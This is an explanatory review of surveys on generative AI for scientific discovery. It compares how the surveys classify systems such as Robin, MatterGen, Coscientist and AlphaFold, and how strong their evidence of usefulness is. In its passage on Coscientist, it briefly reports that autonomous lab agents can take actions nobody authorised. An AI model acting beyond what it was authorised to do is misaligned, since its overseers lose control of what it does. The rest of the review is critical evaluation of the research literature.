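# Surveys of generative models for scientific discovery: the applications they list and the evidence that these are useful

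## What is a generative model for science, and what would count as evidence that it is useful?

A generative model is a computer program that learns the patterns in a large collection of examples and then produces new examples of the same kind. A model trained on text learns to write text, and one trained on a database of crystals learns to propose crystals that nobody has recorded. Scientists now use such models at nearly every step of research, and since 2023 they have published dozens of surveys listing the uses, which include searching the literature, suggesting hypotheses, designing molecules, planning experiments, drafting papers and, lately, running whole projects. An entry on such a list means that somebody has tried the use. Whether the use produces sound science depends a good deal on the kind of model and the kind of test it has passed.

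### Two families of model, and the predictors listed beside them

The better-known family is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns to continue a text one fragment at a time, and with enough text it becomes able to summarise papers, write code, draft plans and suggest explanations. Developers turn an LLM into an agent by running it in a loop in which it chooses an action, such as a search or a piece of code to run, receives the result, and chooses again. The output is still language or code, and King (2026) warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a sentence's plausibility is only weakly connected to its truth. Awad (2025), in *Types of AI and their use in science*, a primer for the International Science Council, gives the example of Galactica, an LLM trained on millions of scientific papers. Its developers withdrew it within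 days because it made up citations.

The other family produces scientific objects, such as molecules, protein sequences or the arrangements of atoms in crystals. One example is MatterGen, developed at Microsoft and described by Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*. It learned from 607,683 stable crystal structures and generates new structures by gradually refining random noise. The older approach, screening, selects the materials with the best predicted properties from a catalogue, so it cannot find anything outside that catalogue. The largest explorations of unknown crystals have covered a million to ten million materials, a tiny fraction of what could exist. With a generator, the user specifies a property, such as a given stiffness, and the model generates candidates meant to have it.

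*Machine Learning for Designing Perovskites and Perovskite‐Inspired Solar Materials*, a survey of solar-cell materials, divides generative models by mechanism into LLMs and diffusion models, which generate outputs by refining noise. The two groups overlap somewhat in what they produce, since researchers also use LLMs to propose new material compositions, as Reddy and Shojaee (2025) point out in *Towards Scientific Discovery with Generative AI*. For judging usefulness, the type of output probably matters more than the mechanism. A chemist can try to make a proposed molecule and measure it, but somebody first has to turn a written hypothesis into something testable.

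AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, belongs to neither family. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the program takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and returns the positions of its atoms. It estimates the structure of a given protein and does not design a new one. Surveys often blur this distinction between prediction and generation. Awad puts AlphaFold 2 under the heading "Predictive and generative AI in biomedicine" and its successor, AlphaFold 3, in the chapter on generative AI. Reddy and Shojaee give GNoME, a DeepMind system whose networks predict which candidate crystals are stable, as an example of large generative models. King does the reverse and mentions molecular generation and protein design under predictive AI. The confusion is partly understandable, since AlphaFold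 3 contains a diffusion model, as Li (2026) notes in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, though its task is still to predict the structure of a complex that the user specifies. AlphaFold 2 has an unusually strong record, so a reader who finds it in a list of generative models may assume that the rest of the list is equally well proven.

### Machine discovery before generative models

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than either family. King, who has built such machines for two decades and so is not a neutral historian of them, starts with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s. It used rules supplied by chemists to search for the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. BACON, by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others, looked for equations that fitted tables of numbers and recovered well-known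 scientific laws. King's own robot, Adam, also ran physical experiments. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report that Adam formed 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes encode 13 enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. It designed growth experiments to test the hypotheses, carried them out with robot arms, and confirmed 12. The team verified three of the 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

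### The research pipeline, followed through one case

Adam's loop is a shortened version of what writers call the research pipeline: literature search, hypothesis, experimental design, execution, analysis, writing and review. Robin, a system of LLM agents from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, covers more of these steps than most such systems, and its developers have published enough detail to follow it step by step.

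Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their system, Robin, the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin's literature-search agents went through 151 papers, and from their reports it generated ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on it. An LLM judge ranked these proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to find a drug that makes the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, swallow more of the debris from light-sensing cells. A second search, of about 400 papers, produced a list of 30 existing drugs, which the LLM judge also ranked.

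FutureHouse's scientists then chose the top five candidates, replaced the test material in Robin's plan with more easily obtained fluorescent beads, ran the experiment, and uploaded the data with a prompt naming the analysis they wanted. The data-analysis agent found that the compound Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased the cells' uptake of beads. Robin then proposed a measurement of gene activity, which the scientists carried out, and a second list of drugs, ten of which they tested. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, already used in Japan to treat glaucoma. It raised uptake 7.5-fold over the control in the agent's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human analysis.

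Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the scientists also wrote the manuscript. *Nature* published the manuscript on 19 May 2026, and Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) repeats the developers' caution that any treatment would need preclinical tests and clinical trials. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) have since added tests in primary human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. They describe the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven, which seems too strong given that scientists changed the test and prompted the analysis. *The more you automate, the less you see* sorts such systems by four stages (hypothesis, experiment, writing, review) and gives Robin a full tick only for hypothesis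 generation.

Ghareeb and colleagues traced the hypothesis back to a single paper, found by the search, in which Y-27632 improved uptake in retinal cells from human donors. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist outside the project, told Tran that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replies that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed these drugs for the dry form, which could be true even if Kording is right.

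### Six levels of evidence

Nearly every system in the surveys, including Robin, has some evidence behind it, but the kinds of evidence differ greatly in what they can support. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that generating many hypotheses does not show that they are valuable, and *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) adds that stronger claims need stronger evidence. Most evidence that developers report falls into six levels.

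| Level | What happens | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model works through a fixed set of tasks with known answers or a scoring rule | It can do tasks of that sort |
| Expert rating | Specialists read the output and judge it | It looks sound to people who know the field |
| Retrospective test | The model has to recover a result that is already known | It can reach a true answer from the inputs it had |
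| Prospective test by the developers | The developers fix the output, then run a new experiment, proof or observation | The output is right, at least under their conditions |
| Independent confirmation | People outside the team check the result | The result does not depend on the team's own hands and choices |
| Measured benefit | Researchers compare work done with the model against work done another way | The model adds something to what people could do already |

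MatterGen's main results are benchmark scores. Zeni and colleagues ran a standard quantum-mechanical calculation on 1,024 of its structures and found 78% within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the most stable known combinations of the same elements. They also found that 61% of MatterGen's structures matched nothing in their reference databases. Such scores are easy to compute and allow fair comparison between models, but a crystal that passes the calculation may still be impossible to make. LLMs can also score well by repeating memorised answers. One popular benchmark asks a system to rediscover 120 physics equations from data, and Reddy and Shojaee warn that an LLM may recite equations it saw in training.

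Expert rating can be used when there is no answer key, but the result depends on the raters. Li's example is The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine-learning papers from idea to finished text. One of its manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold in the first round of review for a conference workshop, though its developers said that the workshop had a lower bar than the main conference. Sometimes the rater is another model. In *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), a single run of GPT-5 Codex graded four automated research systems and gave the top one 29 points out of 30 for quantitative validation. King considers review by a language model insufficient to establish a scientific claim. *Discovery Foundation Models* points out that agreement between two machine reviewers adds little if both use the same base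 model.

BACON's laws came from retrospective tests, and so does one of MatterGen's better results. MatterGen produced more than 2,000 crystals that chemists had already made but that were absent from its training data. Such a result is more informative than a score because the answers are true of the world, but it is hard to make sure that the model was not exposed to them in training. Developers usually rely on dates. Jumper and colleagues, for instance, tested AlphaFold 2 on protein structures that entered the public database after their training data ended. King accepts that such tests are stronger than plain rediscovery but warns that answers can still reach the model indirectly. When an LLM has been trained on a large part of the internet, it is hard to rule out that an older paper or a preprint contained a clue.

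A prospective test removes that worry because there is no published answer to leak. King asks researchers to record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. Developers rarely document all of that, and they choose what to report. Li notes that OpenAI describes its collection of cases in which GPT-5 helped researchers as curated, not a systematic sample. Readers need the hit rate, the share of tested candidates that show the desired property in a real experiment. Zeni and colleagues synthesised one MatterGen compound, found a disordered version of the intended structure, and measured its property within 20% of the target. One such success is compatible with a hit rate of one in two or one in two thousand. A positive result can also support a wrong hypothesis. One of Adam's hypotheses was that a particular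 gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and growth experiments supported this. Sparkes and colleagues later counted the conclusion as wrong because the gene encodes part of a regulatory protein that could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include such regulation.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy was confirmed in a test that was both prospective and independent, which is rare. Every two years since 1994, the CASP contest has asked modellers to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet disclosed, and separate assessors score the entries. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who served as assessors in 2020, call the procedure doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method.

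Independence also comes in degrees. King distinguishes a repeatable result, which the same laboratory can get again with the same equipment, from a reproducible one, which holds up in a different laboratory or with a different operator or instrument. A robot may repeat a systematic error very precisely. When King's group used Eve, Adam's successor, to check statements from the breast-cancer literature, it found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 of them and of reproducibility or robustness for 22. Independent checking is easy in mathematics, because a trusted proof-checking program can do it. A result counts as a verified contribution when it is new, has passed a prospective test or a formal proof, and has held up when people outside the original team checked it. The proposal to use ripasudil for macular degeneration does not yet meet this standard, because peer reviewers have examined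 the paper but the laboratory evidence is FutureHouse's own.

All of this concerns whether an output is correct, but usefulness also depends on how the model compares with the alternatives. A specialist might have reached the same correct result in an afternoon. The Robin study did not compare its list of drugs with one drawn up by ophthalmologists. Zeni and colleagues did compare MatterGen with other methods, though only in simulation. For crystals of three or four elements, the older method of substituting elements in known structures was at least as efficient as MatterGen at finding the most stable compounds. MatterGen was more efficient for crystals of five elements.

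Whether a model appears useful can depend on what it is compared with. King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. A study that compared the combination only with unaided people would have reported a success. Speed and the number of experiments are also easier to measure than the value of the results, and King remarks that one deep explanation may contribute more than hundreds of narrow optimisations.

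A claim can overstate the result of even a good test. Li ranks claims on a scale from L0, where a system has proposed a possible mechanism, through support in a simulation, in one laboratory and in independent data, up to L6, where a finding can support a drug or an engineering use. Li puts much of the evidence for AI science systems around L1 to L3 and finds that public descriptions of them tend towards L4 to L6. One of Li's examples is Google's Co-Scientist, an LLM system whose paper *Nature* published alongside Robin's. On Li's account, the evidence supports the claim that Co-Scientist generated candidate drugs, and that some of them, under expert guidance, acted against particular leukaemia cell lines in the laboratory. It would be careless to conclude that it discovered new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia.

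## What applications do the surveys list, and how do they sort them?

The surveys cover many of the same systems and differ mainly in how they sort them. Some follow the stages of research, from reading the literature to peer review. Others rank systems by how much they do without a scientist, or group them by role or scientific field. Readers can easily miss a use that has no heading, and may think a system near the top of a ranking is better proven than it is.

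### By stage of research

Reddy and Shojaee use four headings: literature analysis and brainstorming, theorem proving, experimental design, and data-driven discovery. Their examples of experimental design include quantum experiments, chemical reactions, gene-editing protocols and clinical trials. Data-driven discovery includes finding drug candidates, new materials and equations, the last of which was BACON's task. They include theorem proving because proof is basic to scientific reasoning, and they hope that theorem-proving systems could derive theories in fields where theory lags behind experiment. They have no heading for writing papers or for peer review.

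*LLM4SR* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) devotes two of its four stages to those two uses. The stages are hypothesis discovery, experiment planning and implementation, scientific writing, and peer review. Literature search supplies material for hypotheses or for a paper's "related work" section, and has no separate stage. The chapter on hypotheses compares 21 methods by their components, such as how they find inspiration, whether they rank their proposals, and whether they check them for novelty, validity and clarity. Luo and colleagues note that the validity check is almost always a model's own judgement, with four exceptions that run the proposal as a program, compare it with data or test it in a simulated physical world.

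*AI4Research* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scheme, with five main tasks. "Scientific comprehension" means understanding a single paper, including its tables and charts, and "academic survey" means finding and summarising many papers. The other three are discovery, writing and peer review. Discovery covers idea mining, novelty assessment, theorem proving, designing and running experiments, and fully automatic research. Peer review includes the editor's first check of a manuscript, matching papers to reviewers, and promoting a paper after publication.

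Chen and colleagues also write the whole pipeline as a formula:

A = A_PR ∘ A_AW ∘ A_SD ∘ A_AS ∘ A_SC

Each A on the right is a model for one task, and ∘ means that the output of one model becomes the input of the next, reading from right to left. A research question passes through comprehension (SC), survey (AS), discovery (SD), writing (AW) and peer review (PR). The formula has no path from a failed experiment back to a new hypothesis, although scientists often work that way. Chen and colleagues then define the goal as maximising the efficiency, performance and innovation of the resulting publications, with no separate term for whether the findings are true.

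*Transforming Science with Large Language Models* (Eger, Cao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) also sorts the applications into five tasks, though not the same five: literature search and summarisation; research ideas and experiments; text such as titles, abstracts and citations; figures, tables, slides and posters; and peer review. Two of these cover parts of a paper, while ideas and experiments share one. The survey's overview of literature tools compares more than 30 products, including Elicit, NotebookLM and Connected Papers. It lists each tool's features, price and the size of the collection it draws on, but not how often its answers are right.

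*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) sorts applications into six stages of research: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. The last two stages produce the manuscript. Neither data analysis nor peer review has its own stage.

### By how much the system does alone

*From Automation to Autonomy* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) ranks LLM systems on three levels. A Tool carries out one explicitly defined task, such as summarising papers or writing a snippet of code, under direct supervision. An Analyst works through a series of steps towards a given goal, while a human scientist defines the problem and validates the output. A Scientist explores an open-ended question across several stages of research with minimal human intervention.

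They combine these levels with six stages of the scientific method: observation and problem definition, hypothesis development, experimentation and data collection, data analysis, drawing conclusions, and iteration. However, they sort only the tools by stage. Zheng and colleagues divide the Analysts by field or type of task, and the Scientists by how they develop and refine ideas. The systems on the top level mostly do research on AI itself, where experiments are computer programs and don't require robots.

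King uses the word "scientist" more strictly. An assistant supports scientific activities under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and runs multi-step computational work but need not act in the physical world. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. King reserves the term AI Scientist for a system that also forms hypotheses and revises them, or whole theories, based on its results. Writing a research paper does not by itself make a program an AI Scientist. When describing the current state of the field, King replaces the assistant with predictive AI, with AlphaFold as the main example.

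*AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates four grades of autonomy: bounded assistance, AI execution that humans verify, pipeline automation, and mature AI-led autonomy. It warns that covering more of the workflow is different from doing research reliably without help. Grading systems by autonomy makes the two easy to confuse, because systems usually move up a grade by taking on more stages.

The newest of these surveys, *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, published 4 December 2026), combines the two kinds of scheme. It links the stages of discovery to rising levels of autonomy, from assistants for single tasks to increasingly autonomous "machine scientists". Giving each stage its own level of autonomy describes many real systems better than giving the whole system a single level. Robin, for example, generated its hypotheses largely by itself but needed people to run every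 experiment. Guo and colleagues expect human researchers to remain central to problem framing, critical judgement and accountability.

### By role, by field and by single task

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, are dissatisfied with both approaches. Sorting by stage, they argue, treats all stages as equivalent and hides how much human checking each one needs. Sorting by autonomy usually leaves out the systems that check other work. Their own scheme, in a version from 2026, has four roles:

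- An Assistant retrieves information, answers questions and drafts literature reviews, while a person directs the work and verifies all of it.
- A Collaborator proposes hypotheses and experimental designs, or helps to carry out experiments, and its results remain candidates until people have validated them.
- A Scientist runs the loop of planning, acting, observing and refining with minimal human direction.
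- An Evaluator judges what people or the other systems produce, by reviewing manuscripts, checking claims against evidence or assessing novelty.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish the roles by autonomy, by the kind of thinking involved, and by whether the system contributes to research or to discovery. They grade the kind of thinking with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that runs from remembering to creating. They define research as evaluating and refining claims through systematic investigation, and discovery as contributing new knowledge that outsiders can verify. They criticize other surveys for putting routine automation and real discovery on the same scale.

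They also give each role a formula. An Assistant, for instance, is a function that takes a question Q, a body of knowledge D and the model's parameters θ, and returns a retrieved passage, an answer or a synthesised text. The Scientist's inputs also include an agent architecture and a set of tools. The formulas mostly label inputs and outputs, and can't be used to calculate how well a system performs its role.

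Sorting by field is more practical for a working chemist or biologist. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the life sciences, chemistry, materials science and physics, and also describes five core capabilities and a four-stage workflow that the fields share. Chen and colleagues have a similar chapter that also covers robotics, software engineering, sociology and psychology. Luo and colleagues describe an older survey of more than 260 LLMs for science across disciplines. That survey concentrates on how developers built the models and what data they used, and has little on where in a research project people would use them.

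Some surveys cover only one task, such as Alkan and colleagues' 2025 review of hypothesis generation. Zhang and colleagues cite that review among the surveys that sort applications by stage, so the surveys do not divide neatly into groups.

### The schemes side by side

| Survey | Date | Way of sorting | Applications covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Shojaee | 2025 | Research task | Literature and brainstorming, theorem proving, experimental design, drugs, materials, equations | No heading for writing or peer review |
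| Luo and colleagues | 2025 | Four stages | Hypotheses, experiments, writing, peer review | No separate stage for literature search |
| Chen and colleagues | July 2025 | Five tasks, then fields | Reading papers, surveying literature, discovery, writing, peer review | No heading for replication |
| Eger and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | Five tasks | Literature, ideas and experiments, text, figures and slides, peer review | No heading for designed molecules or materials |
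| *A Survey of AI Scientists* | October 2025 | Six stages | Literature, ideas, preparing and running experiments, writing | No stage for data analysis or peer review |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2025 | Three levels of autonomy, with six stages | Literature, hypotheses, experiments, analysis, checking conclusions, refinement | General-purpose and domain-specific scientific LLMs, by choice |
| King | August 2026 | Four classes of system | Prediction, agentic research, self-driving laboratories, AI Scientists | No class for peer review |
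| *AutoResearch AI* | May 2026 | Grades of workflow automation | Organising, executing, validating and communicating research | Isolated tools for single tasks |
| Guo and colleagues | December 2026 | Stages combined with autonomy | Literature, hypotheses, planning, tool use, execution, data analysis | Writing and peer review, in the abstract's list of stages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | Four roles | Retrieval and synthesis, hypotheses, experiments, whole projects, evaluation | Models other than LLMs |
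| Wei and colleagues | August 2025 | Scientific field | Autonomous discovery in life sciences, chemistry, materials and physics | Fields outside these four |

### What nearly all of them list, and what few do

Almost every scheme includes three uses: searching and summarising the literature, proposing ideas or hypotheses, and planning or running experiments. Data analysis is nearly as common, sometimes as a separate stage and sometimes as part of the experiment.

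Fewer surveys have separate categories for writing and peer review. Luo et al., Chen et al. and Eger et al. have headings for both. Zhang et al. give evaluation its own role but split writing, with literature reviews under the Assistant and complete manuscripts under the Scientist. Zheng et al. treat reviewing papers as part of drawing conclusions and have no stage for writing.

The surveys give surprisingly little prominence to the design of molecules and materials, considering that a laboratory can test its products directly. Reddy and Shojaee include it under data-driven discovery, and Wei and colleagues sort applications by field, so a reader can look for it there. Surveys organized by the research workflow usually have no heading for it. Those by Luo, Eger and Zheng and their respective colleagues contain a great deal about text and code but rather little about generators of crystals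 or proteins.

The surveys list replication even less often. Zheng and colleagues name it as a topic and cite PaperBench, a test in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 papers from a machine-learning conference. Zhang and colleagues list the same test under experimental assistance. No scheme has a category for repeating other people's laboratory experiments, although the robot Eve has repeated some from the breast-cancer literature.

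None of the eleven schemes has a category for null results, meaning experiments that found no effect, or for laboratory logistics, such as ordering reagents, booking instruments and tracking samples. Zhang and colleagues come closest to covering null results when they suggest that developers should train scientific models on records of failures. Chen and colleagues' sub-heading "Experiment Management" is about the closest any scheme comes to covering logistics.

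These gaps probably reflect what researchers publish more than what models can do. A new method for generating hypotheses is usually easier to publish than a tool that keeps the freezer inventory in order. Readership may also play a part, since Eger and colleagues write mainly for researchers in AI and neighbouring fields. A laboratory manager who wanted to know whether an LLM could save the group a day a week would find little help here.

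### One chemistry agent under several labels

Coscientist's label depends on how a survey sorts applications. It is an LLM agent for chemistry that Daniil Boiko and three colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, and it is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist. It searches the web and technical documentation, writes and runs code, and sends instructions to automated laboratory equipment.

Reddy and Shojaee cite the system as an example of experiment design. Zheng and colleagues class it as an Analyst, their middle level, and call its work "semi-autonomous". King puts it among the agentic systems, although it also ran physical experiments, which King's definition of that class does not require. It would fall under experiment planning and implementation in Luo and colleagues' list of stages, under scientific discovery in Chen and colleagues' list of tasks, and under chemistry in Wei and colleagues'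 list of fields.

Zhang and colleagues give it two roles. Their chapter on Collaborators lists it among several modular chemistry agents that carry out laboratory work under human supervision. Their chapter on Scientists describes it as an early and influential multi-agent laboratory that could "autonomously design and perform complex chemical syntheses". They explain that a role belongs to a system doing a particular task, so one model may have several. That is a fair defence in general, but these two roles differ in how much people had to supervise, which is the point at issue. They also cite the same paper for the failures of autonomous systems, such as errors that accumulate from step to step and actions that nobody authorised.

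All of these labels refer to a single publication by the system's developers. Calling Coscientist a Scientist rather than an Analyst doesn't reflect any additional experiment, outside check or comparison with a chemist working unaided. A system can also rank lower despite a stronger test. Zheng and colleagues rank Coscientist, which worked with real chemicals, below programs that write machine-learning papers, because those programs cover more stages.

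The surveys classify The AI Scientist, one of those programs, even less consistently. Reddy and Shojaee cite it for literature analysis and brainstorming, Luo and colleagues list it among methods for hypothesis discovery, and Eger and colleagues give it as their example of experimentation. Chen and colleagues credit it with introducing fully automatic research. Zheng and colleagues place it on their top level, while King puts it with the agentic systems and, despite its name, not with the integrated AI Scientists.

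### How mature Zhang and colleagues judge each role to be

Unlike most of the other surveys, the one by Zhang and colleagues evaluates each of its categories. They consider Assistants comparatively mature at retrieval and first-pass synthesis but unreliable on open-ended work such as writing a full literature review, where citation errors and unsupported statements still occur. They think researchers who use an Assistant mostly shift their effort from gathering information to verifying it.

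They find that Collaborators widen the range of hypotheses and designs but do not reliably produce validated knowledge. Turning a candidate idea into a claim that someone can defend is the hard part, and more novel proposals tend to be less feasible and have less factual support. They therefore recommend Collaborators for early exploration, when breadth matters more than being right immediately.

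AI systems acting as scientists can complete large parts of a project in constrained settings, but they become less reliable as the number of steps grows. Zhang and colleagues judge current systems better at getting from a question to a report than at reaching conclusions that survive outside verification. They think systems are most credible in this role when they have detailed knowledge of the field built in, something outside the system can check the answers, and people remain involved.

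Zhang and colleagues find that models acting as evaluators give useful first-pass help with reviews and with checking claims, but are too lenient, too vague about flaws in method and poor at judging novelty. In their view, these weaknesses also limit the other three roles, because weak evaluation lets weak output through.

These verdicts are based partly on a comparison of people and models on eight benchmarks. Models did better on ScienceQA, a set of school-level science questions (96% against 88%), and on BrainBench, which asks for the outcome of neuroscience studies (81% against 63% for human experts). People did much better on PaperArena, which requires using tools to reason over scientific papers (84% against 39%), and on ScienceBoard, which requires work with professional scientific software (60% against 16%).

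The comparison includes GPT-4, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gaps on the harder tasks are out of date and some may have closed. None of the eight benchmarks tests an Evaluator, the role on which Zhang and colleagues say the other three depend, although they present the benchmarks as spanning all four roles. Four test Assistants, one tests Collaborators and three test Scientists.

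## How do the surveys choose and weigh their evidence?

Several surveys can include a system on the basis of a single paper, so it matters how survey writers choose papers and handle weak ones. Most surveys of this field appear to be narrative, meaning that their writers include whatever they judge important. In a systematic review, the reviewers set their search and inclusion rules in advance and grade each study they include. Readers can then repeat the search and see which studies the reviewers rejected.

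### A review that grades its sources

*The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of earlier reviews and of research agendas, in which experts propose what to study next. Information systems is the study of how organisations use computing, so the subject only partly overlaps with science. On 12 April 2025, the team searched three databases using a combination of terms for the type of study, generative AI and the field. They found 242 records, or 210 without duplicates. Three researchers screened the titles and abstracts independently, agreed on 74% of them, and settled the rest in a meeting. After reading the full texts, the team kept 18 reviews and 10 agendas.

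The team published its search logs and screening decisions, so outsiders can check the work. One error is visible in the paper itself. The team reports that 49 papers passed the first screening and that 42 remained after it dropped four, but 49 minus four is 45, and the later numbers add up with 45. The team also reports that an audit found one member's data extraction deficient. That person withdrew, and a newly trained colleague extracted the data from those papers again.

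Jarzębowicz and colleagues graded each of the 18 reviews on five questions: whether the reviewers stated suitable rules for inclusion, whether their search was likely to find all the relevant studies, and whether they assessed the quality of those studies, described them adequately, and combined the findings. A yes counts as 1, a "partly" as 0.5 and a no as 0, and the grade is the average. They used a separate set of five questions for the agendas.

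Two people graded every paper and gave the same answer on 97 of 140 items. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, came to 0.47:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.69, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.42. A kappa of 0.47 counts as moderate, so another pair of graders might well have given some different grades.

The reviews scored lowest on whether they had assessed the quality of the studies they included. Four of the 18 had done so fully, three in part, and 11 not at all. One review scored zero on all five questions, but Jarzębowicz and colleagues kept it because they thought the literature was still too small to exclude any paper for a low grade. They print the contributing papers and their grades beside each finding and leave readers to decide how much to trust it.

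This is more than most surveys offer, but the grades measure how carefully somebody reviewed the literature, which is weak evidence that the experiments in it were sound. The method is also slow. The paper appeared in August 2026, 16 months after the search, which is a long time in this field.

### Why Eger and colleagues did without a protocol

Eger and colleagues say their reasons for choosing the narrative method include speed, the breadth of their topic and its dependence on several disciplines. They argue that a narrative survey can connect very different kinds of work, which rigid inclusion criteria would make harder. They do not aim or claim to cover every recent publication.

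Teams of co-authors with expertise in each area started from seed papers they already knew to be influential or technically deep. They looked through the papers that each seed paper cites and those that cite it, and searched databases such as Google Scholar by keyword. They selected papers from this pool based on relevance, the maturity and clarity of the method, the reputation of the journal or conference, and signs of impact such as citations relative to the paper's age. They preferred work that had a well-defined evaluation or that later researchers had used as a reference point.

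Choosing papers by how often they are cited is sensible for showing a newcomer the main methods, but much less suitable for finding out whether those methods work. Researchers cite papers they can build on, and failed attempts rarely offer much to build on. Criticism also tends to come late, and by the time somebody has tried to repeat a result, the original paper has already been cited and included in surveys. Eger and colleagues consider the quality of a paper's method but do not grade individual papers, so the reader cannot tell whether a paper was included for its rigour or its fame. They partly make up for this by discussing limitations under every task.

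Other surveys explain less about how they chose their evidence. Reddy and Shojaee don't describe how they selected the recent advances they cover. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, offers a "selective overview" of salient contributions, such as proved theorems, experimentally validated hypotheses and drug candidates in later stages of development. Because this overview lists successes by design, it doesn't show how many attempts failed for each one that worked.

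Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues (2026) use a method that falls between the two in *From Text to Discovery*, which they call a "systematic scoping review", a type of review that maps a field. They searched Google Scholar with set keywords, found "over 200" papers and kept 151 after screening. They extracted the reported benefits and limitations from each paper, but their method section doesn't describe grading the studies. Their conclusion that LLMs meaningfully accelerate research seems to rest largely on what the original researchers reported, with weak and strong studies counted alike.

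### How a claim about crystals entered a survey

A claim in Reddy and Shojaee's December 2024 survey shows what can happen without such checks. The survey credits GNoME, DeepMind's system for predicting stable crystals, with "an order-of-magnitude increase in known stable crystals". The wording is close to the abstract of the 2023 GNoME paper, in which Amil Merchant and colleagues described an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials "known to humanity". A reader would probably think that chemists now have ten times as many crystals.

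According to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026), GNoME added 381,000 entries to the convex hull, the set of compounds that cannot lower their energy by breaking down into other compounds. These energies come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so "stable" means that a crystal should not decompose according to the calculation. "Known" means that it is in the database. The developers cited 736 structures that other laboratories had made independently, and *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) later matched 17 structures in the database to recent syntheses.

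Doubts about GNoME's compounds were in print before Reddy and Shojaee's survey. In April 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued in *Chemistry of Materials* that there was little evidence that the compounds were new, credible and useful. A month before the survey, *Energy-GNoME* (2024), which searched the database for battery, solar and thermoelectric materials, treated it as a set of "unexplored materials". Reddy and Shojaee report the original claim without the word "predicted" and don't mention the objection. Anyone who cites their survey for the number of known crystals therefore repeats the claim without saying that it rests on calculations.

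King, who cites the same GNoME paper in 2026, writes more carefully of systems that generate "candidate" molecules and materials. Reddy and Shojaee's omission is odd because they are cautious about tests of LLMs. They warn that LLMs may recite known equations and propose tests in simulated worlds whose laws the tester can change, but they do not apply the same caution to GNoME.

### What the more critical reviewers call thin

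Some reviewers say where they find the evidence weak. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who sort systems by role) starts from the premise that AI has so far had limited impact on fundamental science, meaning the discovery of new principles or laws. This definition leaves out most of what the surveys list, including drugs and materials. The paper doesn't count discoveries to support its premise. It also credits Google's Co-Scientist with an "impressive ability" to generate novel ideas.

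A year later Jedlička reports an objection to that ability. The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe argued in May 2026 that others had already investigated a supposedly novel pathway that Co-Scientist suggested targeting in acute myeloid leukaemia, and that the developers had not cited them. He also thought the human contribution was larger than the paper acknowledged. Jedlička puts this in a chapter on limitations, several pages after a chapter on achievements that presents the leukaemia results without mentioning any such doubt. Someone who reads only the life sciences chapter will miss the objection.

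Jedlička also notes that good benchmark scores need not carry over to real research, citing a test by Song and colleagues in which leading models showed systematic weaknesses on research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Jedlička adds that the test conditions may not have been the best possible, so the result does not set a firm limit on what the models can do. Even for AlphaFold, the strongest case in most surveys, the evidence of overall benefit is informal. John Jumper, one of its creators, estimated that it has made structural biology 5 to 10 per cent more efficient, but Jedlička notes in a footnote that this figure is not based on systematic measurement.

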